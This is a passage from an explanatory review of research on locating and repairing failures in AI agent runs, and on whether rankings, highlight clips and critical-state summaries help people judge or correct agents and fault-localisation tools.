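The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (interval 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring one raised it by 32.3. One well-chosen action can therefore turn many runs that the agent would otherwise fail into successes. The study can't establish which model is best at choosing that action, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Diagnoses of the same failure also vary a lot. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the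 same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score on a given failure changed by 21 points on average.

Five of the failures remained unrepaired in every continuation by every model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action can't correct, though the models may also have missed an action that would have worked.

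They also tested the shortcut of always choosing the last step, which matched the label for 67% to 96% of failures in earlier benchmarks. When they made GPT-6.1 Sol act at the last step, its gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points, a loss of 17.1 (interval 6 to 28). By then, the agent may have issued several wrong refunds that one action can't undo. But when models chose the last step freely, the agent succeeded 90% of the time, usually because the run lacked only one final action.

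Correcting a decision can save a run even if the failure began at a different step. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could save the run. Canale and Soulis accept both repairs because an operator mainly wants to know whether a correction works. An engineer who wants to prevent similar failures would probably learn more from step 5.

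A repair found in hindsight may also be hard to find while the run is still in progress. GPT-6.1 Sol watched the same 62 runs as they unfolded, without being told how they would end, and could replace one action just before an irreversible step. It gained 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it read the finished runs. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

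Sometimes the best way to repair a run is to restart it. Shen and colleagues calculate when a fresh attempt with the remaining step budget is sufficiently more likely to succeed than continuing. In a calculation from recorded runs, restarting at that point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. Restarting at the steps that the language-model judges had marked did not improve success.

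### Do rankings help people?

Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that any strong claim about interpretability needs a user study, which they didn't run. They rely instead on two studies of programmers who used fault localisation, and those studies reached different conclusions.

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso gave 24 students two bugs to fix, one in Tetris and one in a library that reads XML files. Each student had a list of lines ranked by Tarantula for one bug and ordinary tools for the other. The list made no significant difference overall. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, those who had the list for the Tetris bug fixed it in about 9 minutes, compared with 14 for the others. The list didn't help significantly with the harder XML bug.

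The faulty line's rank seemed to matter little. In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty line in Tetris from position 7 to 35 for half of them, and the faulty XML line from 83 to 16. Neither change had a significant effect, though a study this small could easily miss one. Students often jumped around the list, looking for lines that fitted their theory of the bug. Of ten students who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the list there. The others continued for ten more minutes on average, so seeing the right line wasn't enough for them to understand the problem.

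Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) responded with *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*. They gave 36 professional programmers 16 real bugs from larger projects. The programmers took an average of 11 minutes per bug with an accurate list, 16 with a mediocre one and 26 without a list. Both lists gave a statistically significant advantage.

But Xia and colleagues placed the faulty line at random, in the top five positions of the accurate list and in positions six to ten of the mediocre one, instead of using a fault localisation formula to produce the lists. The experiment shows that a short list containing the fault saves time, but not how often a real tool can produce such a list. This may explain much of the disagreement, since the faulty XML line was in position 83 of the original list that the students used.

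Neither result transfers easily to policies. A programmer can edit a faulty line, but a neural network has no line of code that determines its decision at step 40. Fault localisation is also meant to put mistakes at the top of its list, while the top of a decision ranking usually contains actions that went well.

Studies that show people an agent's important states address the question more directly. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, selected short clips of Ms. Pac-Man around the states with the largest spread between learned action values. They trained three agents for different lengths of time, and the agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched clips of two agents without seeing the scores, chose the one they would want to play for them, and received a bonus if they picked the better one.

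In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with the selected clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. If half of the people chose correctly with random clips, odds 2.4 times as high would mean about 70% did so with the selected ones. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with the selected clips as with random ones, and 5.2 times as high with a version that avoided similar scenes. People's confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy. In one comparison, the selected clips led to better choices without making people more confident.

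Huang and colleagues tested whether critical states help people decide when to take control. They first showed 72 people either a summary of a Pong policy's success rate or a set of critical states. Some of the sets contained a planted error. People trusted the policy significantly less when it took a wrong action in a critical state, but not when an important state was missing from the set. An omission is harder to notice because the viewer has to think of a situation that isn't shown.

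The second study had 60 participants and two driving policies, one trained for longer than the other. For each policy, each person saw either ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of driving. Only those who saw critical states chose to take control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. Their stated trust also tended to favour the better policy, but not significantly. They were less inclined to take control from either policy in critical situations, which could be dangerous if the states they saw made the policy look better than it was.

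*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared clips chosen by the more varied version of HIGHLIGHTS with summaries written by a language model. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summaries. When they had to match a summary to one of three videos of agents, they did better than chance with both kinds. The difference between the two was not significant, so people's preferences were a poor guide to which summary helped them more.

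Towers and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked 100 people to identify which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Description of expected future rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

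How well people said they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. None of the four explanations ranks decisions, so the percentages don't apply to rankings, but the lack of correlation is a reason not to judge a ranking by whether users say it makes sense to them.

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states both select moments by learned action values. Their experiments test whether people can judge an agent, but not whether they can repair it. To test repair more directly, researchers could give engineers failed runs with a ranking from re-runs, a shuffled list or no list, then apply each engineer's correction and compare the agent's success rate with its rate in factual re-runs.
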